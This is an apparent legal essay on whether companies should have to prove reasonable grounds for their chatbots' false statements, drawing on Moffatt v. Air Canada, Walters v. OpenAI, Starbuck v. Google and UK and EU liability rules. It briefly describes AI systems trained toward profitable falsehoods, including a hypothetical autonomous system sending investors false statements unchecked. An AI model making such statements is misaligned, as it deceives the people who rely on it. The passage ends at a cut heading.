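# What Evidence Could Show That an AI Developer Had Reasonable Grounds to Trust Its Model's Claims

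## The rule and the terms it depends on

Companies increasingly answer the public through chatbots and other AI systems, which write factual statements that no employee reads before the customer does. Some of those statements are false. A law could require the company to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe what its system told people. Lawyers call this a reverse onus, because normally the person who suffers the loss has to prove that the company was careless. The company would need records to meet this requirement, but it is hard to say which ones would be enough.

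In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its reply, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but got no refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, but Moffatt had to prove the case. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system its chatbot was.

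If the burden had been on Air Canada instead, it would have had to show why anyone at the airline was entitled to trust that answer on the day the customer read it. Neither a later correction nor the accurate webpage would have helped. If anything, the webpage counts against the airline, since the company evidently had the information it needed to catch the mistake. It might have helped to have a record from before November 2022 of someone asking the chatbot refund questions and checking its replies against the published policy.

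### The parts of the rule

| Part | What the rule requires | In the bereavement case |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove | The company, which loses if the evidence is even | Air Canada, not Moffatt |
| What it must have had grounds to believe | The factual statement that the system made to the user | That a passenger could claim the lower fare after travelling |
| On what grounds | Evidence on which a careful person would have believed the statement | For example, checks of the chatbot's replies about refunds |
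| At what time | When the system made the statement | 11 November 2022 |
| To what standard | More likely than not | That the airline, more likely than not, held such evidence |

In US law, the near equivalent of "reasonable grounds" is "reasonable basis". The timing requirement, called prior substantiation, is that whoever makes a claim must have support for it before making it.

In the last row, "more likely than not" applies to the company's proof that it had grounds. It does not mean that a system which is right 51 per cent of the time will pass. If a company proves, on that standard, that its tests before release found 99 correct answers in every 100, the court still has to decide whether that rate would have satisfied a careful person. The answer will depend on the subject. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a long proposal for standards of AI truthfulness,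 observes that users may want one standard for legal information and another for television recommendations. Because the rule concerns the company's grounds, a company with good evidence does not breach it just because an answer turns out to be false. A company with no evidence does not meet the rule, even if its system happens to give correct answers for years.

The full rule is hypothetical. England and Wales, for example, have no AI-specific liability legislation, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

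### Legal and evidential burdens

"The company must prove it" can mean two different things, and the difference can decide a case. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), in *Burden of Proof* (2019), takes its definitions from Australia's federal Criminal Code. A legal burden requires a party to prove that something is so. An evidential burden is lighter and requires the party only to point to evidence that suggests "a reasonable possibility" that it is so. The Legal Action Group describes the legal burden by its effect, which is to determine who bears the consequence when nobody can establish the issue.

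For Air Canada, the lighter burden might have meant producing a log of fifty test questions about fares, with the chatbot's replies. That would have put the matter in issue, and Moffatt would then have had to show that the log did not amount to reasonable grounds. A full reverse onus moves the legal burden, so Air Canada would also have had to persuade the tribunal that the fifty questions were the right ones and that the results were good enough. If the arguments on each side were equally strong, the airline would have lost.

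Who has to prove reasonable grounds depends on how the statute is worded. Under the Australian criminal code, a defendant bears only an evidential burden unless the statute expressly says otherwise, requires the defendant to prove the matter, or presumes it "unless the contrary is proved". That default rests on the presumption of innocence, a criminal-law principle. Civil statutes sometimes reverse the burden outright. Under section 15(2) of Australia's Age Discrimination Act 2004, as *Proving discrimination* notes, the respondent has to show that its condition or requirement was reasonable. The ALRC accepts that a reversal may be justified even in criminal law where an issue is peculiarly within the accused's knowledge. A company's test records seem to fit that description, but that alone is not enough to justify moving the burden.

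### Claims by a model and claims about it

A model's claim is a factual statement that the system makes to a user, such as that a form is due within 90 days or that a shop opens at nine. A claim about the model is a statement the company makes about the system, such as that its assistant answers policy questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. Different laws may apply to the two, but the company's evidence for its claim about the system is also evidence for each answer the system gives. If the 98 per cent figure is sound, someone who picks one of the assistant's policy answers at random, knowing nothing else about it, has reason to be 98 per cent confident that it is right. This evidence is weaker for questions unlike those in the test, so a rate measured on baggage questions is poor support for an answer about bereavement.

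What a company says about its system can also affect whether it is liable for the system's statements. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on unintended harms caused by AI. According to *New tech old law part 2*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, an organisation may be liable for a chatbot's false statement if it presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf, or if it states or implies that the output is accurate. The summary recommends telling users that the output may be inaccurate. Under a reverse onus, such a warning would help the company by lowering the confidence with which the answer is presented, but it would give no reason to think the answer true, and it would be written proof that the company knew about the risk.

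### Developer and deployer

The developer is the company that trains a model, and the deployer is the company that puts it in front of users. One company may do both, but often there are several others in between. The Law Commission of England and Wales, in *AI and the Law* (2025), lists seven steps from collecting data to monitoring the finished system, any of which a separate firm may carry out. Its example is a diagnostic system used by a healthcare provider. The provider can stop using the system at any time but may have had little control over its design. The firm that prepared the data for the system's specialised training has no contact with patients but may have influenced the system a good deal. The Commission thinks it is currently unclear what duties each of them owes.

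The evidence is split between the developer and the deployer in the same way. A developer can test a model on thousands of general questions, but it usually will not know an airline's refund rules. The deployer has the rules, the instructions it gave the system and the complaints, but may know almost nothing about how the model was built. Evans and colleagues divide responsibility by the source of the falsehood. The developer is responsible if the system does not robustly aim at truth. The "principal", who decides where the system runs and may set its objectives, is responsible for instructing it or otherwise causing it to be untruthful. Neither should be sanctioned if an outside source misled the system and there was good reason to trust that source, but this does not excuse a company that feeds its own system misleading information.

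Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the Taskforce's view that English law will not usually hold the developer of a general-purpose model liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. A reverse-onus statute would have to specify which company must prove what. If it referred only to "the company", each could point to records that the other holds.

### Error and dishonesty

Many false answers are hallucinations, false statements that a model produces as if they were fact, and the word implies no intent to mislead. Whether a system can be dishonest at all depends on whether it has anything like beliefs. Evans and colleagues are cautious about this. They would ascribe a belief to a system where doing so predicts its behaviour in situations it handles competently, and where the belief corresponds naturally to the computations that cause the behaviour. With that in place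 they define three properties, each of which holds for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest and undeluded system is truthful, because it says what it believes and its beliefs are true. Honesty alone is not enough. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would answer that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, because it had learned from text in which people say so. A system that "believed" this would be honest but wrong in saying it.

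They also define an AI lie without reference to intent, as a false statement that some process has strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. In their example, a company produces such lies by accident when it trains a system to write headlines and rewards it for clicks. Some false headlines attract more clicks than true ones, so training makes similar falsehoods more likely, even though the company never asked for them and the system may barely represent the difference between true and false. Evidence that nobody meant to deceive would then be accurate, but it wouldn't help a reader decide whether to trust the headline.

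A company therefore needs separate evidence that its model is accurate and that it is honest. A test can show that a model reports what it believes without showing that the belief is correct. A high accuracy score does not show whether the few remaining falsehoods are random or occur where they do the most damage. Evans and colleagues think that accuracy and honesty together would be good evidence that the rare falsehoods are not the damaging kind.

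### Why the grounds must concern the system

A court can ask what the people who wrote and approved an advertising slogan knew. A chatbot's sentence reaches the user as soon as the system generates it, so no one at the company had any view on whether that particular sentence was true.

*AI and the Law* discusses how autonomous AI systems make it hard to apply laws that depend on a state of mind. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence, among other things, to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement in order to induce someone to enter an investment agreement. The Commission imagines a company that hands all its correspondence with investors to an autonomous AI system. The system learns that false statements about the company's products bring in more agreements, and starts sending them without human checks. The company knew that the system was making statements,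 but "it was not aware it was making any particular statement", so knowledge is hard to establish. Recklessness is also hard to establish, because a prosecutor would have to show that the company was aware of the risk of false statements and unreasonably took that risk. The company can reply that the risk looked remote given how it had developed and tested the system.

Ignorance protects the company in that example. Under a reverse onus it would not, because a company that had never examined its system's output would have no evidence to put before the court. But the rule then needs an interpretation of "grounds to believe the statement" that applies even when nobody held the belief. The natural one treats the model like a measuring instrument. A nurse who reads 39.2 on a thermometer has reasonable grounds to believe that the patient has a fever, and those grounds are facts about the thermometer: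 its type, its last check and how it was used. Likewise, a company's grounds for believing a model's claim have to be facts about the system that produced it and how well that system answers similar questions. But a thermometer measures only temperature, while a general-purpose model attempts nearly any question, so a company cannot assume that a check on one sort of question covers another.

The company also cannot fill the gap by asking the model why it gave the answer. The Commission warns that such explanations are not necessarily reliable, because the same statistical process that produced the answer also produces them.

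### The negligent-falsehood standard

*Truthful AI* offers the most developed attempt at a standard that does not depend on states of mind. Its central term is "negligent suspected-falsehood", or "negligent falsehood" for short, meaning a statement that is "unacceptably likely to be false", where "it should have been feasible for an AI system to understand this". The term includes "suspected" because the people judging a statement will not always know the truth either, and "negligent" because it would be unfair to penalise a system for a statement that all the available information supported. The definition refers to *an* AI system, so a system is judged by what AI of the day can do, whatever its own abilities. Otherwise, the paper points out, an unscrupulous company could escape the standard by deploying a system that seemed weak.

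Whether a statement is negligent depends on the information the system had access to, the ability of contemporary AI to understand the topic, and the standard of evidence appropriate to the field. Evans and colleagues deliberately leave out why the system made the statement. They doubt that anyone could check the honesty of an arbitrary system, and they expect that a rule against dishonesty alone would reward developers for building systems whose beliefs nobody can read. Such a rule could also reward systems that come to believe whatever is advantageous to say. Evans and colleagues also leave out harm, which takes a lot of work to trace and is easy to miss.

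To judge negligence, evaluators could compare a system's claim with what other AI systems built for similar purposes would say in the same situation. The paper's example is a sales system that claims a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only UVB. If almost all comparable systems would say something significantly more truthful, or say that they did not know, the claim was negligent. The method fails in a new field with no comparable systems, and also where the same incentive leads every seller's system to make the same false claim.

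The alternative is a benchmark test. Evaluators with all the known facts give the statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and a panel of benchmark AI systems scores it too. The statement counts as a negligent falsehood if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the evaluators give the hat claim 0.1. The claim is a negligent falsehood if the benchmark systems give it 0.2, but it is excused if they give it 0.8, because AI systems of the time could not recognize the error. Scoring single statements consistently is difficult, as the paper acknowledges, but the threshold can rise as systems improve.

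Air Canada's chatbot would probably have failed either test, since the correct policy was on a page one click away. Even if the chatbot had no access to that page, the airline, as the chatbot's owner, would plausibly be responsible under the paper's approach for information it should reasonably have supplied.

Two kinds of body would apply the standard. Certifiers would assess a system before release, so they would need extensive access to it and some assurance that the company later deploys the same system. Adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenge afterwards, so they would need recorded conversations with enough context to interpret them. The paper suggests adding organisations that try to elicit falsehoods from deployed systems and publish the results, much as consumer groups test products. It treats political capture of these bodies, and the censorship that could follow,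 as a serious danger.

None of this settles who carries the burden of proof, and the two rules can lead to different verdicts on the same answer. Suppose a company's careful tests show that its system is 99.5 per cent accurate on refund questions, but one of its wrong answers is a blunder that any rival system would have avoided. That answer is a negligent falsehood, yet the company may well have had reasonable grounds to trust it. Suppose another company tests nothing, and its system repeats an error that every system of the day would have made. The answer is excusable by the standard of *Truthful AI*, but under a reverse onus the company loses because it has no evidence to show.

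## Who has to prove what today, and whether the burden should move

Courts in Georgia, British Columbia and Delaware have heard claims over false statements by companies' chatbots. In each case the claimant had the burden of proof, and the court learned little about how the system worked or how often it was wrong.

### What the courts have seen

Mark Walters is an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to ChatGPT's answer, the suit accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its funds. Walters was not a party to the suit, and nobody had accused him of either. He sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI in May 2025, which ended the case before trial.

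*Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the judge's three independent reasons for ruling against Walters. No reasonable reader in Riehl's position could have taken the answer as fact, Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that the answer had done him no harm. On fault, Walters had to show at least negligence, but he produced no testimony, documents or expert report. The ABA Journal reported that his lawyer argued from what "a prudent man" would take care not to do, but this was not evidence. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The judge found that OpenAI had gone to "great lengths to reduce hallucination in ChatGPT" and had warned users about errors, and that this ruled out malice.

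If the burden had been on OpenAI, it would have needed different evidence, something like a measured rate at which ChatGPT invents accusations when asked to summarise a lawsuit. Evidence of effort does not show reasonable grounds, because a company can work hard to reduce errors and still have a system that makes many of them. Even a low rate might not have helped, because ChatGPT first replied that it could not open Riehl's link to the suit and gave the false account only after he asked again. It is hard to see what grounds anyone could have had for trusting a summary of a document the system had not read. With the burden reversed, OpenAI might well have lost on fault, but it would still have won the case on either of the judge's other two reasons.

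Jake Moffatt, the passenger who sued Air Canada over its chatbot's advice on bereavement fares, had hardly more evidence than Walters but won. The Civil Resolution Tribunal required him to prove that the airline had been negligent. He had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and an email in which an airline employee admitted that the chatbot's words were "misleading". Nobody gave evidence about how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, and the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The tribunal still found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. Air Canada argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but it could not explain why customers should trust one page over another or check one against the other.

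The tribunal also drew an adverse inference, meaning it assumed that Air Canada had withheld evidence because the evidence would not help its case. This inference covered only the price of a bereavement ticket, which the airline was "best positioned" to prove. Since Air Canada offered no figure, the tribunal accepted the $380 each way that Moffatt remembered from a phone call. It could have drawn the same inference from the missing test records but didn't need to, because the contradiction between the chatbot and the webpage was enough. A passenger would have had a harder case if no page on the website had contradicted the chatbot's wrong answer.

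In the third case, the court has not yet considered the evidence. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October 2025. They included false accusations of rape and an invented criminal record, and Google does not contend that any of them is true. In July 2026 Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether he could possibly succeed. Starbuck will later have to prove that the particular people at Google who were responsible for the statements acted with actual malice. He must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". The judge noted that there is little case law on who those people are when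 an AI system generates the statements, and she declined to rule out the company's legal department.

Two of Starbuck's allegations rest on output from Google's AI about itself. The output supposedly included admissions that the AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust the AI's output about itself while treating its output about him as false. Adams let both allegations stand because they might be true. The output is very weak evidence for them, since a system that generates false criminal convictions can also generate a false user count. Google's logs would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

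Most other American claims have stopped earlier. Lambert reported in October 2025 that a claim against Microsoft had gone to arbitration and that Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta had settled within four months. In a third case, a Minnesota solar company and Google were still disputing which court should hear the claim. Settlements and arbitration usually keep a company's test records out of public view, so later claimants can't learn from them.

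### The UK Legal Statement

England has no comparable ruling yet, but it has the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which the barristers Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted. The statement does not bind courts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it and probably find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

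The Taskforce leaves the burden of proof on the claimant. Someone who sues in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused a foreseeable loss. If no one was at fault, whoever suffered the loss bears it, with a few exceptions. One exception is a duty that an organisation cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to keep patients safe. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that uses an outside company's diagnostic tool. The trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it took every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

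Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that, for false statements by chatbots, the Taskforce suggests looking for carelessness in the acts that allowed the output, such as decisions about design, testing and deployment, rather than in the output itself. In a case like Moffatt's, the careless act might be that nobody gave the chatbot the fare rules, or that nobody tried it on refund questions before launch. This approach is sensible because a chatbot cannot be careless in the legal sense, but it makes the claimant's task harder. A passenger can easily show that an answer was wrong, but needs the airline's records to show that the chatbot was badly tested.

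Slaughter and May also mention that liability for misrepresentation may be statutory. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party whose false statement led someone into a contract must prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A customer who bought a ticket because of a chatbot's answer might therefore already benefit from a reversed burden of proof. The customer would first have to show that the company made the statement, and Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a company. The Taskforce thinks a court would probably say yes for an authorised chatbot on a business's own website. If so, the company would have to show that its testing and design decisions had been careful, and the customer would no longer have to find the careless one.

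According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce also says that if a defendant's failure to record or keep information helped to create the uncertainty, a court may draw inferences against the defendant or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. The Taskforce is discussing causation, or whether the defendant's failure led to the loss, but the same reasoning could apply to carelessness. That would give companies a reason to keep records without moving the burden of proof. But a court need not draw the inference, so neither side can count on it before the trial. Enyo Law advises lawyers to ask early whether audit logs, model cards (a developer's summary of a model's uses and limits) and testing documents exist and how to preserve them.

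### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union planned a separate AI Liability Directive but dropped it. It still has the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules.

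Liability under the Directive does not depend on fault. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A manufacturer cannot escape by showing that it was careful, although it has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. Two devices ease the claimant's task. If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, within limits that protect trade secrets. In some situations the court must also presume part of the case:

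| What has happened or what the claimant has shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | Defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use and so caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
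| Complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The company can rebut each presumption, so these rules reverse the burden only in particular situations. Suppose a health app's chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a painkiller and a user ends up in hospital. The user could present a screenshot and the hospital's records and ask for the company's tests of dosage answers. If the company has bad results and hides them, it faces a presumption of defect. If it never tested, it has no results to disclose, and the first presumption does not clearly apply. The user might then have to argue, under the last row of the table, that the system is too complex for an outsider to prove the defect.

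The Directive would not have helped Moffatt or Walters, because it does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation, the usual results of a false statement. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a defect in the software or merely information. Treating it as a defect seems better for a chatbot, because the software generates the answer and does not just store it, but no court has settled the point.

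Strict product liability is narrower still in the UK, where it currently applies only if the AI is part of a physical product such as a robot, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Tom Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the Legal Statement. The Law Commission is reviewing whether to extend strict liability to software.

### Reasons to move the burden

The simplest reason to move the burden to the company is that the company has the evidence. Anyone who wants to show that a chatbot was badly tested needs the test questions, the results, the company's instructions to the chatbot and the complaint log. In a large lawsuit, the claimant can demand these and pay an expert to read them. Moffatt was asking for $880 and had no lawyer, so an expert would have cost many times the value of the claim. Losses from wrong answers are often this small, and few people will sue over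 them if they first have to prove what went on inside the company.

A company can also test its chatbot more easily than its customers can check the answers. If an airline asks its chatbot two hundred questions about refunds and corrects the errors, every later customer benefits. Otherwise each customer has to check the answer separately, and many will not know where to look.

The law of actual malice gives a company a reason not to look for false statements, because knowing about one leaves it worse off. In Walters, as Adams notes, the plaintiff had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing that the answer would probably be false. A thorough internal study of invented accusations might have provided some. English law may create a similar incentive. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks that an application developer who issues updates to address known risks may be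 more likely to have taken on a duty of care. The firm recognizes this perverse incentive but expects the fear of breaching a duty that exists anyway to outweigh it. Reversing the burden of proof would remove most of the advantage of not knowing.

A simple calculation, of the kind that economists use to study accident law, shows when this would change a company's behaviour. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 harmful wrong answers a year, and each costs a user $100. The total loss, L, is $1 million. A testing programme would cost $300,000 and prevent half of the loss, so it is worth having: it saves users $500,000. Assume also that a company which runs the programme counts as careful and wins any case against it, and that a company which doesn't run it has to pay for some share, s, of the total loss. The company cares only about its own costs, so it will test if

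s × L > cost of testing.

With these numbers, the company tests only if s is above 30 per cent. Suppose that under the ordinary burden, few people sue and some of those who do cannot prove carelessness, so an untested system costs the company 20 per cent of the loss, or $200,000. The company then saves money by not testing. Now suppose that reversing the burden makes claims easier to win, and so encourages more people to sue. If that raises the share to 50 per cent, or $500,000, the company saves money by testing.

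The result depends on how many injured users claim. If only one in ten does, s cannot rise above 10 per cent whoever has the burden, and the company still won't test. A claim rate that low seems realistic for small losses, since many users never discover that an answer was wrong. Reversal would then have to be combined with group actions or with a regulator who can demand the evidence without waiting for a victim to sue. The calculation also assumes that courts require the right amount of testing. If they accepted only a programme that cost $450,000 and prevented $350,000 of loss, the company would still buy it to avoid paying $500,000, and $100,000 would be wasted.

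### Costs of moving it

A company that fears liability can test its system more, but it can also make the system answer fewer questions. Suppose one kind of question is too unusual to test. An answer is worth $2 to the user on average and earns the company 15 cents, but there is a 1 per cent chance of an error that costs the user $50. The expected loss is 50 cents, so the user is better off with the answer. If the company has to pay for 20 per cent of the losses, each answer costs it 10 cents on average and it will still answer. If it has to pay for 50 per cent, each answer costs it 25 cents and it will refuse. The user then loses an expected net benefit of $1.50 because the company bears much of the risk of an error but receives little of the benefit of a good answer.

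This is a serious objection to a reverse onus that covers every question, but it is weaker where the company could easily have tested or where a mistake is very expensive. If the possible loss in the example were $5,000 instead of $50, the expected loss would be $50, and a refusal would be the right result. Companies also have options between answering confidently and refusing. An airline's chatbot can link to the fare policy, and a general assistant can give a tentative answer and explain its doubt. A rule that requires strong grounds only for confident answers would encourage these options. But if courts apply the same standard to tentative answers, companies have little reason to offer them.

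Testing also costs small companies more per customer. Running two hundred test questions costs a hotel with forty rooms about as much as it costs a chain with four thousand rooms. The hotel probably bought its chatbot from a firm that built it on another company's model. A&O Shearman calls companies in this position the "squeezed middle". They may be liable to their customers but unable to pass that cost on to the developer of the underlying model. They may also be unable to get the developer's test records.

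A sensible statute would make each company prove only what it could reasonably have known. The hotel can check answers about its own rooms, prices and cancellation terms, and it can stop its chatbot from answering anything else. It would have to rely on the developer's documents for evidence of the model's general reliability, so the statute would also need to require developers to provide them. A lighter alternative is to give small companies only an evidential burden. This would deal with companies that have never checked whether their chatbots are reliable. It would do less for someone in Moffatt's position, who would again have to pay an expert to explain what was wrong with the tests.

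### Free speech and the burden of proof

In the United States, the Constitution limits how far the burden can move. *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986) concerned newspaper articles linking a businessman, Maurice Hepps, to organised crime. Pennsylvania law presumed that a defamatory statement was false and made the newspaper prove that it was true. The Supreme Court struck this rule down by five votes to four. A private person who sues a media company over speech of public concern has to prove both that the statement was false and that the publisher was at fault.

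The majority accepted that its rule would let some false statements go unpunished, because in some cases nobody can prove the truth either way. It thought the alternative was worse. A newspaper that had to prove everything it printed would hold back true stories it was not sure it could prove in court. The example of the 15-cent answer showed the same effect, but more is at stake here, since true reports about powerful people benefit many readers who never pay for them.

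A rule about reasonable grounds could still require the claimant to prove that the statement was false before the company had to prove that it had grounds. This would avoid only part of the problem in *Hepps*, because the Court also left the burden of proving fault on the claimant, and a lack of reasonable grounds is a kind of fault. The obstacle is greater in a case like Starbuck's, because a public figure must prove actual malice. The Court left open whether its rule protects defendants outside the media, and it is unclear whether a chatbot company is one of them, so it would be risky to draft a statute on the assumption that the rule does not protect chatbot companies.

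Advertising and other commercial statements receive less protection. Canada's Supreme Court considered a reverse onus for them in *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group* (1991). The company had advertised holidays at "wholesale prices", and prosecutors charged it with false or misleading advertising. They had to prove that the advertisement was false or misleading. The company could then escape conviction by proving that it had made an error despite taking reasonable precautions and exercising due diligence. It argued that this burden violated the presumption of innocence.

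The Court upheld the reverse onus, again by five votes to four, even though a conviction could lead to prison. The majority reasoned that a business that chooses to enter a regulated market accepts responsibilities, and that it knows what precautions it took. A prosecutor would find it almost impossible to prove that a company had not been diligent, because the company holds the evidence. The Court did strike down a further condition, that the company promptly correct the advertisement, because a business could be convicted under it without having been negligent.

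The burden in *Wholesale Travel* is very close to the one a reverse onus would place on an AI company. If it is acceptable in a criminal case, it should be easier to accept in a civil claim for a few hundred dollars. But *Wholesale Travel* was about a seller describing its own prices, while *Hepps* was about a newspaper reporting on someone else, and AI systems make both kinds of statement. The argument for reversal is much stronger when an airline's chatbot explains the airline's fares than when a general assistant answers a question about a politician. A statute could therefore start by reversing the burden only for statements that a company's system makes to customers about the company's own products, prices and terms. That rule would have covered Moffatt but not Walters or Starbuck.

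### Disclaimers

Companies may reply that none of this is necessary because they already warn users that the system makes mistakes. Walters lost partly because of such warnings. English law also gives them some weight. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a provider is less likely to count as the maker of a statement if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and says it has not reviewed it. Enyo Law explains that in defamation, a clear warning can affect what the words mean to a reader and whether they do serious harm.

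A warning should count for something, because someone who knows that a source is unreliable has less reason to rely on it. A company that openly offers a rough tool should not have to meet the standard of an encyclopedia. But in Walters, Riehl had more than the warning to make him doubt the answer. He had already seen the system fail to open the document, and OpenAI's expert also pointed to contradictions in the output. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that Riehl admitted he had not believed the answer. Within about 90 minutes he confirmed that it was false, and he never published it. Most users have no such clues, and many don't have the time or skill to check.

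A standard warning also appears beside both right and wrong answers, so it cannot help the user tell them apart. If a chatbot is right 95 times in 100, the user can ignore the warning or check all hundred answers to find the five errors, and checking them all would undo most of the work the chatbot saved. A specific warning is more useful. If Air Canada's chatbot had added that it could not confirm the rule on claims after travel, Moffatt would have known what to check before buying a ticket. To write such a warning, the company has to know where its system is weak, which it usually learns by testing.

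Adams would not assume that Google's warnings defeated Starbuck's claim, because she did not know what they said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. A company that relies on a disclaimer should have to prove these things, ideally with a record of the screen as it appeared on the day. Even then, the warning reaches only the user. Someone else was using ChatGPT when it produced the accusation against Walters, and that person's use did not mean Walters had agreed to OpenAI's terms.

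A disclaimer also doesn't always free the company from having to show that it tested the system. The Taskforce thinks that a provider who disclaims the individual answers may still be implying something about how it developed or tested the tool, or how accurate the tool is. For example, a company that offers a chatbot for tax questions implies, even with a disclaimer, that someone has checked whether the chatbot can answer them, and that implied statement is also false if nobody has.

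## What existing laws have accepted as reasonable grounds

For decades, courts and regulators have decided whether speakers had reasonable grounds for statements about hired barges, a sunburn product, mobile networks and company accounts. A person was behind each statement, so applying these decisions to a chatbot's answers requires further argument. But the decisions show which records have satisfied a court and which have not.

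### Two sellers in England

Under section 2(1) of England's *Misrepresentation Act 1967*, even an honest party whose false statement led someone into a contract must pay damages for the loss unless it proves that it had "reasonable ground to believe" the statement and did believe it up to the time of the contract. A seller who discovers the mistake before signing but says nothing therefore loses the defence. The section gives no damages to someone who has a right to redress under the consumer regulations of 2008, which limits how far it could help an airline passenger.

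The England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Howard Marine and Dredging Co. Ltd v A. Ogden & Sons (Excavations)* (1977) shows how hard it can be to prove reasonable grounds. Ogdens, an excavation contractor, needed barges to carry clay out to sea and dump it. Howards had two German-built barges for hire. At a meeting in July 1974, Howards' marine manager, O'Loughlin, told Ogdens that each barge could carry about 1,600 tonnes, when the true figure was about 1,050. Ogdens hired the barges, discovered the problem after months of slow work and stopped paying. Howards sued for the unpaid hire charges, and Ogdens counterclaimed for £600,000.

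O'Loughlin had taken his figure from Lloyd's Register, a directory of ships that people in the trade called "the Bible". The Register, in one of its rare mistakes, gave the total weight each barge could carry as 1,800 tonnes, and he deducted an allowance for fuel and so on. Lord Denning thought that such a respected source gave O'Loughlin reasonable ground for what he said, but the other two judges disagreed. Howards also had the barges' original German documents, which gave 1,055 tonnes, and O'Loughlin admitted that he had seen that figure.

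O'Loughlin said he preferred the Register because the German figure was for fresh water and because people who deal in such barges talk about volume, not weight. Lord Justice Bridge rejected both reasons. O'Loughlin knew that the difference between fresh and salt water was 30 tonnes at most, and an interest in volume is no reason to prefer one weight to another. A ship's own documents would normally be more reliable than a directory that takes its figures from elsewhere. Howards had therefore failed to prove reasonable ground.

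Bridge doubted that Howards owed Ogdens a duty of care under the ordinary law of negligence, or that the evidence showed a breach if they did. On his view, Ogdens would probably have lost if they had needed to prove carelessness, but they won because the burden was on Howards to disprove it and Howards could not. The contract also said that Ogdens, by accepting the barges, agreed that they were fit for the work, but the majority refused to let Howards rely on that clause.

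A seller met the same burden in *Cooper and another v Tamms*, an Estates Gazette report of a dispute over a London flat sold in 1983. The buyers' solicitors asked whether the seller, Shirley Tamms, knew of any woodworm, rising damp or rot, and she answered no. The floor had extensive wet rot. Before the sale, a director of a damp-proofing firm had looked under it for about 15 minutes and told her that all of it needed replacing. She suspected he was just trying to get work, so she asked a surveyor friend of her husband's for a second opinion. He had 23 years' experience but no formal qualifications. After about 50 minutes under the floor, he told her that she had "damp-related problems" that would cost £500 or £600 to fix. He made a practice of not mentioning rot to laypeople, because the word frightened them.

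The buyers lost because they had not relied on Tamms's answer. The judge added that she would have won even if they had, because she had reasonable ground to believe it. She would have been open to criticism if she had ignored the firm's warning, but she was entitled to trust a careful second opinion. That finding was generous, because her answer went further than anything the surveyor had told her. The judge described her as young and inexperienced, and a company that sells AI systems shouldn't expect the same leniency.

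O'Loughlin and Tamms each had two conflicting sources. He chose the less reliable one and could not justify the choice, whereas she had someone check the floor again. A company with one good and one bad set of test results for its chatbot is in a similar position. It would do better to run another test than to defend relying on the good results later.

### The FTC's reasonable basis

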